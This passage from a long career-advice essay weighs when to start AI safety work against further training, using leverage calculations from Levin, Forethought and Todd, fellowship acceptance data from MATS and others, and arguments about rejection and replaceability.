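Others take organisational work they dislike. Rodriguez described someone who might thrive as an engineer but, because AGI may come within a few years, becomes an executive assistant at an AI lab and hates it. Lawsen thought this was so clearly wrong that few people would do it, but Rodriguez thought people did. Lawsen then said that listeners whose own case was milder weren't "totally off the hook", and that considering work clearly outside one's skill set because it might have an impact slightly sooner was one of the biggest red flags.

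Todd says that when 80,000 Hours surveys organisations it considers impactful, many name operations among their biggest shortages, including management, accounting and recruitment. Although this makes good operations managers more useful, it does not give people who are reluctant to do the work a better reason to take the job. An organisation that badly needs someone to run its finances gains little from an engineer who dislikes the work and leaves after eight months.

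These cases also show that 80,000 Hours' bet, though good for someone who can go back, can fail for someone who can't. A lawyer with ten years' experience could spend two years on AI policy and probably return to practice without much trouble. But the student who refuses the internship can't ask for it again in two years, and the supervisor may have no place left. Todd hinted at this when he said that people who bet on the shortest scenario probably won't have burned too many bridges, "depending on exactly what you're doing". Before making a hurried move, people should list the options they would no longer have if they changed their minds in 2028. If the list is short, they lose little by hurrying.

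### Heroes and burnout

In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky warned against rushing into an AI job that is a mediocre fit. He thought it better, if necessary, to stay out of the field while building skills and waiting for a great fit. He also thought a fanatical attitude, in which this is the most important time ever and "time to be a hero", was unhelpful and could do harm. He recommended working intensely but sustainably, staying mentally healthy and making good decisions.

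Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he was writing with a longer timeline in mind. He put the chance of AI that could automate scientific progress at more than 10% within about 15 years. Waiting three years for a great fit would sacrifice less on those odds than on Christiano's. Someone who follows Karnofsky's advice today should probably wait months rather than years for a great fit, and use the time to learn something.

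The warning against heroics is more convincing, because the work needs judgement, and frightened and exhausted people tend to judge badly. Karnofsky thought that in most of these jobs people can't simply take instructions and apply a narrow skill.

Burnout is a state of exhaustion, detachment and falling effectiveness that follows prolonged stress at work. A heavy workload, little control over the work and a lack of support all make it more likely. A graduate working alone on a self-imposed mission to prevent a catastrophe may have a heavy workload and almost no support. An assistant who hates the job may also have little control over the work.

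Working fewer hours can be the better choice if longer hours risk burnout. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone could work 45 hours a week indefinitely, or 60 hours with the extra 15 only half as productive. The longer week gets about 17% more done, but suppose it also brings some chance that the person burns out after the first year and leaves the field. If they have five years left in which their work matters, an 18% chance of burnout is enough to make the longer week the worse choice. If they have two years left, the chance would have to reach about 29%.

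A shorter horizon justifies somewhat harder work. Someone who was certain of having only one year would have little reason to save their strength. But nobody has that certainty, and on Christiano's odds, a person who works as hard as possible for the next twelve months will probably still be needed afterward. Someone who expects AI to change everything in four years is in a similar position to a student four years from graduation. Each month is about 2% of the total, which is too much to waste but leaves room for rest and for learning things that aren't useful right away.

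### When to start at once

The clear exception is someone who already has a good offer, such as the research engineering job that Lawsen would tell people to accept. They will do useful work if AI arrives in two years, and if it takes fifteen, they will have gained experience that few training courses could provide.

He added that there are reasons to hesitate if the job would mean giving up a lot of skill development, or if it isn't what the person is most excited about in the long run. One test is whether the job would still be attractive if advanced AI were twenty years away. If it would, the person can accept without settling the question of timelines. If they want it only because they expect advanced AI soon, they should look harder at who would manage them and what they would be able to do after a year.

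Some people should start now, even without a job offer. A security specialist with twenty years' experience may need only a short introduction to how AI companies protect their models. Another year of general preparation would add little, employers could use the specialist's skills immediately, and the specialist could probably return to ordinary security work if AI developed more slowly than expected. The argument's fourth claim is very likely true for this person, though it is false for many students, and applying for jobs this month would be sensible.

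## Calculating when a person's work would matter most

Many people need to calculate when their work would matter most, though a security specialist who could help an AI company next month hardly does. Suppose someone has been offered both an entry-level job in AI policy and a place on a two-year master's course. The degree would make them better at the work but delay their start by two years. Whether the improvement is worth the wait depends on when people will make the decisions that shape AI, how much one more person could affect those decisions, and how good this person would be at the work by then.

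### The formula

Divide the future into periods. For each plan, multiply three numbers in every period and add up the results:

impact of a plan = sum over all periods of (importance × leverage × usefulness)

**Importance** is the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in that period. A decision that could prevent a catastrophe counts for more than a minor one, and the shares for all periods add up to 100%. The shares allow for uncertainty about dates, so a period can have a large share because AI will probably arrive then, or because the decisions would matter enormously if it did.

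**Leverage** is how much a given amount of work changes those decisions, compared with the same work in another period. If a hundred people are working on a question now and ten thousand will be working on it in 2035, one more person would probably make a bigger difference now than in 2035.

**Usefulness** is how much good work the person would do in the period under this plan. It covers their skill, position and hours worked. Someone who studies for the whole period scores zero, and someone who works for half of it gets half their usual score. The scale doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every plan.

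The factors multiply because a period has no value if any one of them is zero. For example, a very good researcher achieves nothing in years when there is nothing left to decide, and neither does someone who spends a crucial year in lectures.

### A two-year master's degree

In *Timelines to what?* (June 2026), Trevor Levin of the funder Coefficient Giving compares doing a master's in public policy with going straight into an entry-level policy job. In his example, the degree runs from January 2027 to December 2028, and afterwards the person has 40% more impact each year than if they had gone straight into the job. The advantage disappears after 2036, because by then employers care more about the rest of the person's CV.

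Someone who treats the end of 2033 as a deadline finds that the job and the degree are tied. The job gives them seven years of work at the ordinary rate, or 7 × 1 = 7. The degree gives them five years at the higher rate, or 5 × 1.4 = 7.

Levin objects that people will make important decisions over many years, both before and after AI reaches any particular milestone. He took his estimates of importance from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Levin says Greenblatt's views imply about a 25% chance that AI companies will fully automate their research by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031. Yet Greenblatt puts only about 15% of the importance before 2029, and puts 40% after 2036.

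| Period | Importance | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage | Usefulness with the job | Usefulness with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1 | 0 |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 1 | 1 |

Without leverage, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 + 40 = 100. The degree scores slightly higher, at (25 + 20) × 1.4 + 40 = 103.

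Levin then supposes that work counts for three times as much before 2029 as in 2029–36, and for a third as much after 2036. The fourth column shows each share multiplied by its leverage, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%. With this weighting, the job still scores 100 but the degree scores only about 74. Levin compares this to a fire, where it is better to turn up at once with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

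### How easily the answer changes

Levin stops there, but anyone can test his conclusion by changing the inputs. The checks below go beyond what he published.

A person who gets the degree gives up all their impact before 2029, which is 15 points multiplied by the leverage of that period. They gain 40% of the 45 points in 2029–36, which is 18. The loss and gain are equal when early leverage is 18 / 15 = 1.2, so the degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 is worth over 20% more than later work.

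The degree has to raise yearly impact by a third of the early leverage. At a leverage of 1.2 it has to add 40%, and at 3 it has to add 100%, making the person twice as useful. Few people could expect that from two years of public policy courses, though it might happen if an employer refuses to consider anyone without the degree.

The answer is just as sensitive to the importance assigned to each period. If decisions before 2029 account for 18% of the total instead of 15%, and the other shares shrink in proportion, the degree is the worse option even with no adjustment for leverage. Anyone who finds Christiano's odds of superintelligence by November 2027 believable would probably assign those decisions well over 18%.

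Students can also do useful work while they study. At a leverage of 3, this student would need to achieve 60% as much during the degree as they would have in the job. That seems unlikely during a taught master's but realistic during some research degrees. Lawsen argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that a PhD is usually more like an entry-level research job than more years of school, apart from a first year or two of classes in the American system.

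Much longer plans can also be worthwhile after the adjustment. If someone has no impact on AI until the end of 2036, they keep only the last 13% of the adjusted total on Levin's figures. They would still have more impact overall if they were then about eight times as useful as they would otherwise have been.

The figure of eight assumes that the person who starts now never improves, which is too pessimistic. If their usefulness instead rises from 1 before 2029 to 2, then 3, and finally 4 after 2036, the person who waits has to reach about 16 on the same scale.

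### Is work before 2029 worth three times as much?

Levin got the multipliers of 3 and 1/3 by adapting the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he warns that they may be "totally wrong". He gives two reasons for a number above 1, both taken from Greenblatt. The first is that the problem will be less neglected if AI takes longer, because many more people, including world leaders, will turn to it and existing projects will have had time to pay off. The second is that people can aim better at the near future, because they know roughly which companies, countries and techniques will matter in 2028 but can only guess at those of 2038.

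The field's growth rate gives a rough check on the neglectedness argument. Todd recalled in a forum comment that a typical answer in a survey of people in effective altruism was that ten times the resources would achieve three times the impact. If that pattern holds, an extra person adds about 30% as much once the field is ten times larger. The middle of Levin's first period is about five years before the middle of 2029–36. If the AI safety field grows by 10% a year over those five years, early work is worth about 1.3 times as much as later work. At 20% growth the figure is 1.6, and at 40% it is 2.4.

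All of these are above 1.2, so neglectedness alone is enough to outweigh the benefit of Levin's degree. But they are below 3, so a better degree could still be worthwhile. At a leverage of 1.6, a course needs to raise yearly impact by about 53%, which is much easier than doubling it.

In 2023, Lawsen used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, whose users gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 and a 9% chance that it already existed. On those odds, someone who delayed their career by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, even if all work after AGI was useless. The delay would be worthwhile if it made them a bit more than twice as impactful. Lawsen treated every year before AGI as equally valuable, which amounts to using a leverage of 1 throughout.

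One commenter replied that he had left out a large factor, the field's growth. The field was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and early recruits bring in later ones. Some research also has to happen in order, so a hundred people can't do in one year what ten people can do in ten years. The commenter thought an extra year of labour now might be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years' time.

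Lawsen accepted the point but thought other omissions had the opposite effect, including the value of research leads who can guide newcomers as the field grows. He also argued that people who do a PhD mostly skip their most junior years of work, which are probably the least valuable.

If he is right about research leads, leverage depends on the person as well as the year. As more junior researchers enter the field, each may have less leverage, but someone who can supervise six of them may have more, because there may not yet be six good juniors to hire in 2027. This is a reason for people who would make good supervisors to spend time learning to supervise, but it doesn't justify a degree for anyone who would return to the same junior job.

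Two people who agree on when AI will arrive could still choose opposite plans, because leverage also depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely overall will probably see most of the danger in cases where AI arrives unusually early, before anyone has prepared, so work on short timelines has the highest leverage for them. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may believe that only a slow arrival gives humanity much chance, and should concentrate on that case.

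Politics can matter as much. A person who expects the current US administration to ignore advocates of AI safety might estimate that policy work in Washington will have less leverage before January 2029 than after, which would favour Levin's degree. Someone with good contacts in that administration would reach the opposite conclusion.

If a person takes the job and AI progress turns out to be slow, they can usually still do a degree in 2029. Lawsen noted that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, which makes starting a PhD less risky than it looks. But he also pointed out that someone who learns that timelines were short only when AGI arrives has learned it too late to switch.

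### What success would be worth

The leverage debate so far has been about how much a person can change. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) adds the question of how much the change would be worth. Preventing an AI takeover is more valuable if people would go on to build a good future than if a dictator would take power.

The note compares three cases, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, the leader is very likely an American company and the world is much as it is today. In the 2035 case, businesses and governments have had a decade to get used to AI, and China may well be ahead. In the 2045 case, the US and China are about equally likely to lead.

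For people trying to prevent a takeover, Forethought multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of a future without a takeover. Its two authors each estimated that value by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other disasters, such as rule by fewer than 20 people or a great-power war. Their estimates for the 2027 case were very different, at 0.21 and 0.044, but both were higher for the 2035 case, by 29% and 54%, which they round to 30–50%.

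The 2027 case does worse mainly because a sudden leap could let a small group seize power. If the US dominates, one author put the chance of a coup there at 22% in the 2027 case and 10% in the 2035 case. The 2045 case also does worse, mainly because an authoritarian government is more likely to be in charge.

Assuming the two cases are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition.

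For funders, the note instead suggests focusing on dates nearer 2035. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, charities will have more money than they can usefully spend, because nobody can train researchers or build organisations that fast. With more time, funders can increase their spending gradually, and may eventually be able to pay for human-level AI workers to do safety research. The note tentatively suggests dates as late as 2045 for people trying to improve the future after takeover has been avoided, for example by preventing coups, since humanity is more likely to have survived to enjoy the improvement.

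Forethought's estimate also changes Levin's calculation for people who work on preventing AI takeover. If success is worth 30–50% more in the later period, an early leverage of 3 falls to between 2 and 2.3, and the job still comes out ahead of the degree. An early leverage of 1.6, the figure from 20% annual growth, falls to between about 1.1 and 1.2, which makes the job and the degree roughly tied again. This adjustment is rough, because Forethought's dates differ from Levin's periods and the survey respondents behind his figure of 3 may already have allowed for some of the difference in value.

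The authors don't put much trust in their own numbers. They had expected longer timelines to look better, and say they could easily have ranked short timelines highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. One author's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 in the note. Correcting this small error cuts that author's estimated advantage for 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%, but doesn't change the order.

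### When rising ability meets falling leverage

Todd comes closer to defending long preparation. He told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that a person's ability to help rises over time while the leverage and neglectedness of AI work fall, and that the best year for their impact is where the two trends cross. He therefore suggested planning for a scenario slightly later than the shortest of his three.

The best year is the one in which ability multiplied by leverage is highest. A person reaches it when their yearly percentage gain in ability no longer makes up for the percentage loss in leverage. Two crossing curves are a good illustration, but the crossing point doesn't identify the best year, because ability and leverage have no common unit and where the curves cross depends on the scales.

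Levin's figure for leverage falls ninefold from the first period to the last, or about 20% a year over ten years. A person's usefulness has to grow by 25% a year to offset that, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Suppose a new graduate becomes 40% more useful in their first year, 35% in their second, 30% in their third, 25% in their fourth and 20% in their fifth. Their work would matter most three or four years from now. The work of a professional whose usefulness grows by 5% a year would matter most now.

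This agrees with Todd's advice that younger people should usually plan for somewhat later dates than established people. But it leaves out importance, and someone choosing between two plans still has to add up all the years, since people also do useful work outside their best year.

Todd also argued that ten years of working up through government could bring a 10- to 100-fold gain. A person who started in January 2027 would finish those ten years as Levin's last period begins, so the earlier thresholds apply. A tenfold gain exceeds the eightfold threshold but not the sixteenfold one, which applies to a person who would also have improved by starting now. A hundredfold gain exceeds both.

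However, few people who join a government reach an influential position in ten years, so the calculation should use the average over all possible outcomes. If one entrant in five becomes 10 times as useful and the rest become twice as useful, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, well below eight. If one in ten becomes 100 times as useful and the rest become twice as useful, the average is 11.8. On these figures, spending ten years working toward an influential position makes sense mainly for people who have a real chance at exceptional influence or who can do some good along the way.

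In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast episode from the same month, Todd said that the timeline that matters for a career is the time until a person's most impactful years. He said those years are probably just before and after AGI, but if change is slow, there could be important work for another 10 or 15 years. He thought everyone should plan over at least five to ten years.

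He added that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so it is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. That is slightly too generous, because training for one of the five years leaves only four to make up the loss, which requires a 25% gain, or more if leverage is falling. But he also said that many people can gain far more than 20% in a year, for example by retraining in machine learning, and for them the conclusion holds.

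### A student, a lawyer and an official

Three invented people show how much career stage matters. On their scale, a new graduate in a first AI policy job scores 1.

The student has two years of a degree left. If they drop out to work on AI now, they score 0.2 before 2029, 0.8 in 2029–32 and 1.5 after that. If they finish the degree, they score 0 before 2029, 1 in 2029–32 and 2 after that.

The lawyer has ten years' experience and could move into AI policy now. They are considering a two-year master's first, which would make them 20% more useful for the rest of their career.

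The official is a political appointee who advises on AI and scores 10. They will probably lose the post when the US administration changes in January 2029, and would then score 3 as an outside expert.

| | With Levin's leverage | With no adjustment for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Finishing the degree wins by about 16% | Finishing wins by about 28% |
| Lawyer | Moving now wins by about 49% | The master's wins by 2% |
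| Official | 72% of their future impact comes before 2029 | 37% comes before 2029 |

The student should finish the degree either way. The next two years may be the most important, but the student can do so little work in them that even tripling its value makes little difference. Leaving to work now would break even only if the student could already do about half as much as a new graduate. A student with an offer from a strong safety team might manage that, and should redo the calculation with their own numbers.

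On Levin's figures, a two-year degree would be worthwhile only if it made the lawyer permanently almost 80% more useful. A three-month course would need to make them only about 6% more useful, because it would take up just an eighth of the first period. The short course is therefore the better option for a lawyer who feels unprepared.

The official has the least reason to wait. With Levin's leverage, they lose about 9% of everything they would ever do about AI for every three months they spend preparing, so even a good fellowship is hard to justify if it takes them out of the post. They could still read in the evenings, or hire someone who knows the subject.

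When a person's work would matter most depends on the kind of work as well as their career stage. Forethought points out that a candidate for a junior political office is more promising if AI takes until 2035 or 2045, because the first office can lead to a more powerful one. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most useful if AI comes soon. So a junior policy analyst who could finish such a plan this year might contribute more before 2029 than a senior academic who is ten years into building a new field.

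### How far to trust the numbers

The shares of importance are rough answers given in a conversation by one researcher, Greenblatt, whose forecasts have changed quickly. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, and called such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". A far smaller change, from 15% to 18% in the share of importance that falls before 2029, would reverse the unadjusted result for Levin's degree.

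Other careful people have changed their minds just as fast. In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027. By July, he could imagine it happening in 2027 and found 2028 plausible, though he still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Nobody knew how many of a researcher's skills AI would need before it could improve itself without people, and even automated researchers might have to wait for computing power.

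A person can do the calculation twice in a few minutes, once with an early leverage of 1 and once with 3. If the same plan comes out ahead both times, as it does for the student, they can follow that plan without worrying about timelines. If the answer changes, as it does for the lawyer, reading more forecasts probably won't settle it. The lawyer would learn more by asking five people who hire for AI policy jobs whether they would give someone with the master's more responsible work, and whether they would hire the lawyer without the degree.

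## Misreading rejection and replaceability

People who want to work on reducing AI risk will probably get more rejections than offers, whatever their background. Many read too much into the first few rejections and give up. Others never apply, or turn down an offer, because they think someone else would do the job about as well.

### The entry market in 2026

MATS is a ten-week research fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance, and one of the best-known ways into the field. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage, so the 2026 figure may not be a real increase, but the long fall seems to have stopped. MATS has grown along with demand and now runs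 three cohorts a year instead of two.

Other programmes are similarly selective. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. Many fellowships reportedly take fewer than 3%. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, or about 6%.

Despite these rates, roughly 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish a fellowship in 2026, a large number for a field that employs a few thousand. Not all of them are new, because some people do several fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time online programme.

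In February 2026, forum user Nick (2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* how this fits with the constant calls for more people. Nick wrote that every new post on the organisation's job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and that this didn't look "neglected" at all.

### Short of people, but not of applicants

Part of the answer comes from 23 interviews that MATS conducted in the last quarter of 2025 with hiring managers, research leads, founders and funders. John Teichman, who did all the interviews, calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on governance are based on less evidence.

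Teichman concluded that technical organisations mainly lack senior people who can supervise juniors. Suppose a research group has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and 14 of the 15 junior places are full. If 300 people apply for the last place, the group has to reject 299 of them, however good they are. It would still gladly hire a sixth senior researcher, who could supervise three more juniors.

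Groups in this position want recruits who need little supervision, and they have little room for mistakes. Teichman found that they rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone whose judgement they trust. Praise from an ordinary professor counts for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* gave the less flattering explanation that staff with little recruitment experience don't know what a good candidate looks like, so they play safe and favour people they already know.

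The roles that stay hard to fill mostly need experience:

- researchers who can choose a good question and work on it alone;
- research managers and senior operations staff, such as a head of operations;
- policy staff who understand both AI and how a government actually works;
- people who make grants, of whom AI safety has only a few dozen worldwide.

Technical organisations also want people who can run experiments quickly on somebody else's research agenda, but they expect AI to take over more of that work. They expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Teichman heard that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept.

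MATS trains researchers for these employers, so it has some interest in finding that fellowships matter. Its own records also show that it wasn't short of people willing to mentor for winter 2024–25. The 87 who applied wanted 223 fellows between them, when MATS expected to have room for 80. It was short of places, or of mentors it rated highly enough. Still, mentoring someone for ten weeks is much easier than managing them for years, so the employers could well be right about their own shortage.

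Low acceptance rates also make each applicant's chances of getting a place somewhere look worse than they are. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten programmes, each with 30 places. Every programme accepts 3%, but there are 300 places in total, so 30% of the people can get one. The other 700 will probably apply again next season, which keeps acceptance rates low.

### What selection measures

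A rejection is evidence about an applicant only to the extent that the selection process measures something that matters. MATS has published an unusually frank analysis of its own process, which helps show how well selection does this.

In summer 2026, an AI model screened out the applicants who clearly fell short, about 10% of the total. AI models then scored the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. That left 804 people, who applied to particular "streams", each run by one or more mentors. Mentors ranked 189 of them. Of those, 126 got offers straight away and the other 63, one in three, went on a waiting list.

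According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, when an applicant whom a stream ranked is randomly paired with one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure is that high partly because people with low scores rarely reached the streams. Among applicants who reached them, it drops to 68%.

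A stream's choice could also be wrong. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. Information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, but the groups had only 55 to 67 people each, and in groups that small even irrelevant information will seem to explain something. MATS concluded that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

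The coding test did worse. Applicants with high scores were clearly more likely to get in, but MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between test scores and mentors' ratings.

These results exaggerate the noise somewhat, because mentors could rate only the people who got in. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who plays best among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall and the short ones had to be exceptional in some other way to get there. Coding ability may still matter among all 2,203 applicants, just as height matters a great deal in the general population. The ratings are also imperfect, since MATS (2026) found that mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. So the analysis is good evidence that close decisions near the top are unreliable, but weak evidence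 that early rejections are unreliable.

Selectors also look for different things. MATS found that streams studying the inner workings of AI models strongly valued maths and research skills, while those working on controlling AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Pivotal says a strong match with a particular mentor can matter more than an applicant's overall background.

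The same applicant can get very different results from similar programmes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) described applying to seven programmes with a first-author conference paper and two enthusiastic references. MATS rejected yeedrag despite a perfect score on its coding test, and MARS, another mentorship programme, also sent a rejection. Yeedrag was accepted by Astra, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley, and by ERA, which yeedrag believed had made offers to about 1% of its applicants, compared with about 8% at MATS. SPAR, which took about 18%, first sent a rejection by mistake, then corrected it after two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised to hear of it. If yeedrag had applied only to MATS and MARS, they would have received only rejections.

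### Four final rounds or twenty first rounds

Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that people often say their failed applications are good evidence that they won't succeed in a field. When he asks how many times they applied and how far they got, he sometimes learns that they applied for four extremely competitive roles, reaching the final round for two and the round before that for the other two. He thinks such a person hasn't applied for enough jobs, and perhaps hasn't aimed high enough.

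Suppose a strong candidate reaches the final round in half of their applications and gets an offer from one in four of those rounds. Each application has a 12.5% chance of leading to an offer, so the candidate has a 59% chance of getting no offers from four applications and a 12% chance of getting none from sixteen.

Twenty first-round rejections are stronger evidence that a person isn't ready for a type of role than twenty final-round rejections. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that they are ready, and that ready people pass the first round 30% of the time, while others pass 10% of the time. Five first-round rejections should lower their estimate to 22%, and twenty should lower it to under 1%. If they instead passed all four of their first rounds, their estimate should rise to about 99%. Rejections in the final rounds wouldn't then lower it much, because even ready people are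 usually rejected there.

The figure for twenty failures assumes that the rejections are independent, but they may all have the same cause, such as a CV that hides the person's best work. By the formula used earlier for friends who listen to the same podcast, twenty results that correlate at 0.3 count as about three independent ones, which would lower the estimate only to 32%. This is a good reason to follow Lawsen's advice and have someone check the CV after about five early rejections, before applying further.

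Lawsen thinks it may be reasonable to stop trying to move into a type of role "right now" after twenty early rejections from jobs that seemed within reach. He said the right number depends on the field, and that it might be ten, or twenty might be far too few. A person who stops at that point has learned something about their present chances in one kind of job, but much less about how they would do in two years or in a different job.

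When interpreting a result, how many people a round eliminates matters more than how early it comes. Nine in ten applicants to MATS in 2026 passed the first stage, so passing was almost no evidence that an applicant was close to being accepted, but failing was a fairly clear sign that something was wrong with the application.

### The pyramid

Lawsen suggests that people judge their whole application strategy instead of each result. Someone looking for work should expect most applications to fail at the first stage, but a decent share to pass. At each later stage, somewhat fewer than half of the remaining applications should pass.

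An applicant with a 40% chance of passing each of four stages can expect 40 applications to lead to 16 second rounds, about six third rounds, two or three final rounds and one offer. At those odds, 39 rejections would be a normal result.

The shape of the pyramid also helps someone decide where to apply next. Someone who nearly always passes the first stage can try more ambitious roles. Someone who never passes it should fix their CV or add some less competitive roles. The pyramid is meant for people who need a job or want to change field. It doesn't suit someone who is happy at work and applies for one dream job a year, since nearly all of those applications could fail without anything being wrong.

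Lawsen's numbers fit the current market surprisingly well. A fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants over four equally selective stages passes about 42% at each stage. At that rate, an average applicant would need about 33 applications for each offer, and there may be only a dozen suitable fellowships in a season. Someone who applies only to fellowships will therefore often end the season without an offer, so it makes sense to apply for ordinary jobs as well.

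### Stopping too early and applying for too long

In 2026, 567 MATS applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. People who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again, and some had improved in the meantime, so the gap doesn't show that a second attempt more than doubles anyone's chances. Still, mentors ranked 86 returning applicants, who would have missed that if they had treated an earlier result as final.

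The opposite mistake is to apply for a year and build nothing. *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* argues for making many applications and fitting independent projects, reading and short courses into whatever time is left. That is good advice for someone who has spent six months preparing to apply, but much worse for someone who has already sent thirty applications with the same CV.

The seven applications that yeedrag described took about 60 hours, or nearly nine hours each. At that rate, 40 applications would take about 350 hours, or nine full working weeks. If each application has a 3% chance of success, twenty give a 46% chance of at least one offer. Someone who makes only ten and spends the other 90 hours on a project would need the project to raise their chances to about 6% per application to do as well. An online course seems unlikely to double their chances. Work with a researcher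 whom employers know seems more likely to, because a trusted recommendation counts for so much. The finished work will also still be on their CV next season.

Much of the time spent applying goes into later stages, though. Pivotal's main form should take under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. A 3% chance of a fellowship is worth an hour and a half, so it makes sense to fill in many short forms and be choosier about long essays. After every ten applications or so, a person can check what they have added to their CV since the last ten.

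Some programmes now send a different rejection letter to people who nearly got in, so it's worth reading the letter closely. Others send everyone the same few sentences, which contain no information beyond the result. After a late round, it's also worth politely asking for feedback.

Lawsen, who says he is terrified of rejection, found it helpful to notice what an application process was testing. He had never practised writing one long document for hours under a time limit, so he could infer little about his other abilities from doing badly at it. Rodriguez asked friends to congratulate her whenever an employer turned her down.

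### "Someone else would do it"

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do a job about as well if a particular person didn't take it. The standard example is medical school, which has a fixed number of places and many more applicants. If one good applicant stays away, someone with slightly lower exam marks becomes a doctor instead. The first applicant would therefore add much less good by becoming a doctor than the total good a doctor does.

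Lawsen thinks the idea made sense when 80,000 Hours first used it for cases like this, but that it misleads people who apply for jobs on problems such as AI risk. Suppose Maya has an offer from a safety organisation, and Jonas is the runner-up. Maya would add 10 in the job and 5 in her next-best option, while Jonas would add 8 and 6. Maya reasons that she should decline, because she would add only 2 more than Jonas in the job, which is less than the 5 she could add elsewhere.

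| | Maya adds | Jonas adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya accepts | 10 in the job | 6 elsewhere | 16 |
| Maya declines | 5 elsewhere | 8 in the job | 13 |

She should accept. Her mistake was to subtract the value of what Jonas would do in the job without adding back what he would do if he didn't get it. If she takes the job, he will do something else worth 6.

If Jonas's alternative were worth only 1, she would be right to decline, because accepting would give 10 + 1 = 11 and declining would still give 13. The two choices break even when his alternative is worth 3. The medical school argument rests on the unstated assumption that this value is low, because the applicant who misses out will do little for anyone's health.

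Jonas may also take a job that would otherwise have gone to a third person, who then displaces a fourth. Nobody can follow this chain very far, but the effect of Maya's decision depends on how it ends. If the last person takes a useful job that would have stayed empty, her decision has in effect added a whole worker to the field. If the last person gives up and leaves, the field gains only the better matches between people and jobs along the way.

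### How much better is the first choice?

The 10 and the 8 are also open to dispute. Lawsen, who had hired people himself, said that some jobs need so many skills at once that a perfect fit can be "miles better than a good fit". He added that having more applicants can even widen the expected gap between the best and the second best.

That depends on how ability is distributed. If it follows a bell curve, the expected gap between the top two applicants shrinks from about 0.54 standard deviations with ten applicants to about 0.36 with a hundred. The gap grows only if a few people are extraordinarily good, which the output figures for startups suggest but the output figures for cooks don't. An employer who can't reliably tell the top candidates apart will also often give the job to someone who is really second or third best. MATS's analysis suggests this happens a lot, so someone in Maya's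 position is probably less far ahead of Jonas than the employer thinks.

If she and Jonas would do the job equally well, at 9 each, the total is 9 + 6 = 15 if she accepts and 9 + 5 = 14 if she declines. She should still accept, but now only because Jonas has the better alternative. When the top candidates are close, the decision depends almost entirely on what each would do otherwise.

### Let employers compare

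Maya can't do these sums before she applies, because she doesn't know that Jonas exists. When the other strong candidates care about the same problem, Lawsen's rule is to apply wherever you think you would do the most good, then take the offer where you would do the most. Employers see the whole pool, so they can compare candidates much better than she can. If Jonas is the better candidate, they can choose him, and Maya has lost a few hours. If she doesn't apply because she feels replaceable, they can't choose her even if she would have been far better. Rodriguez pointed out that people who lack confidence are especially likely to make this mistake.

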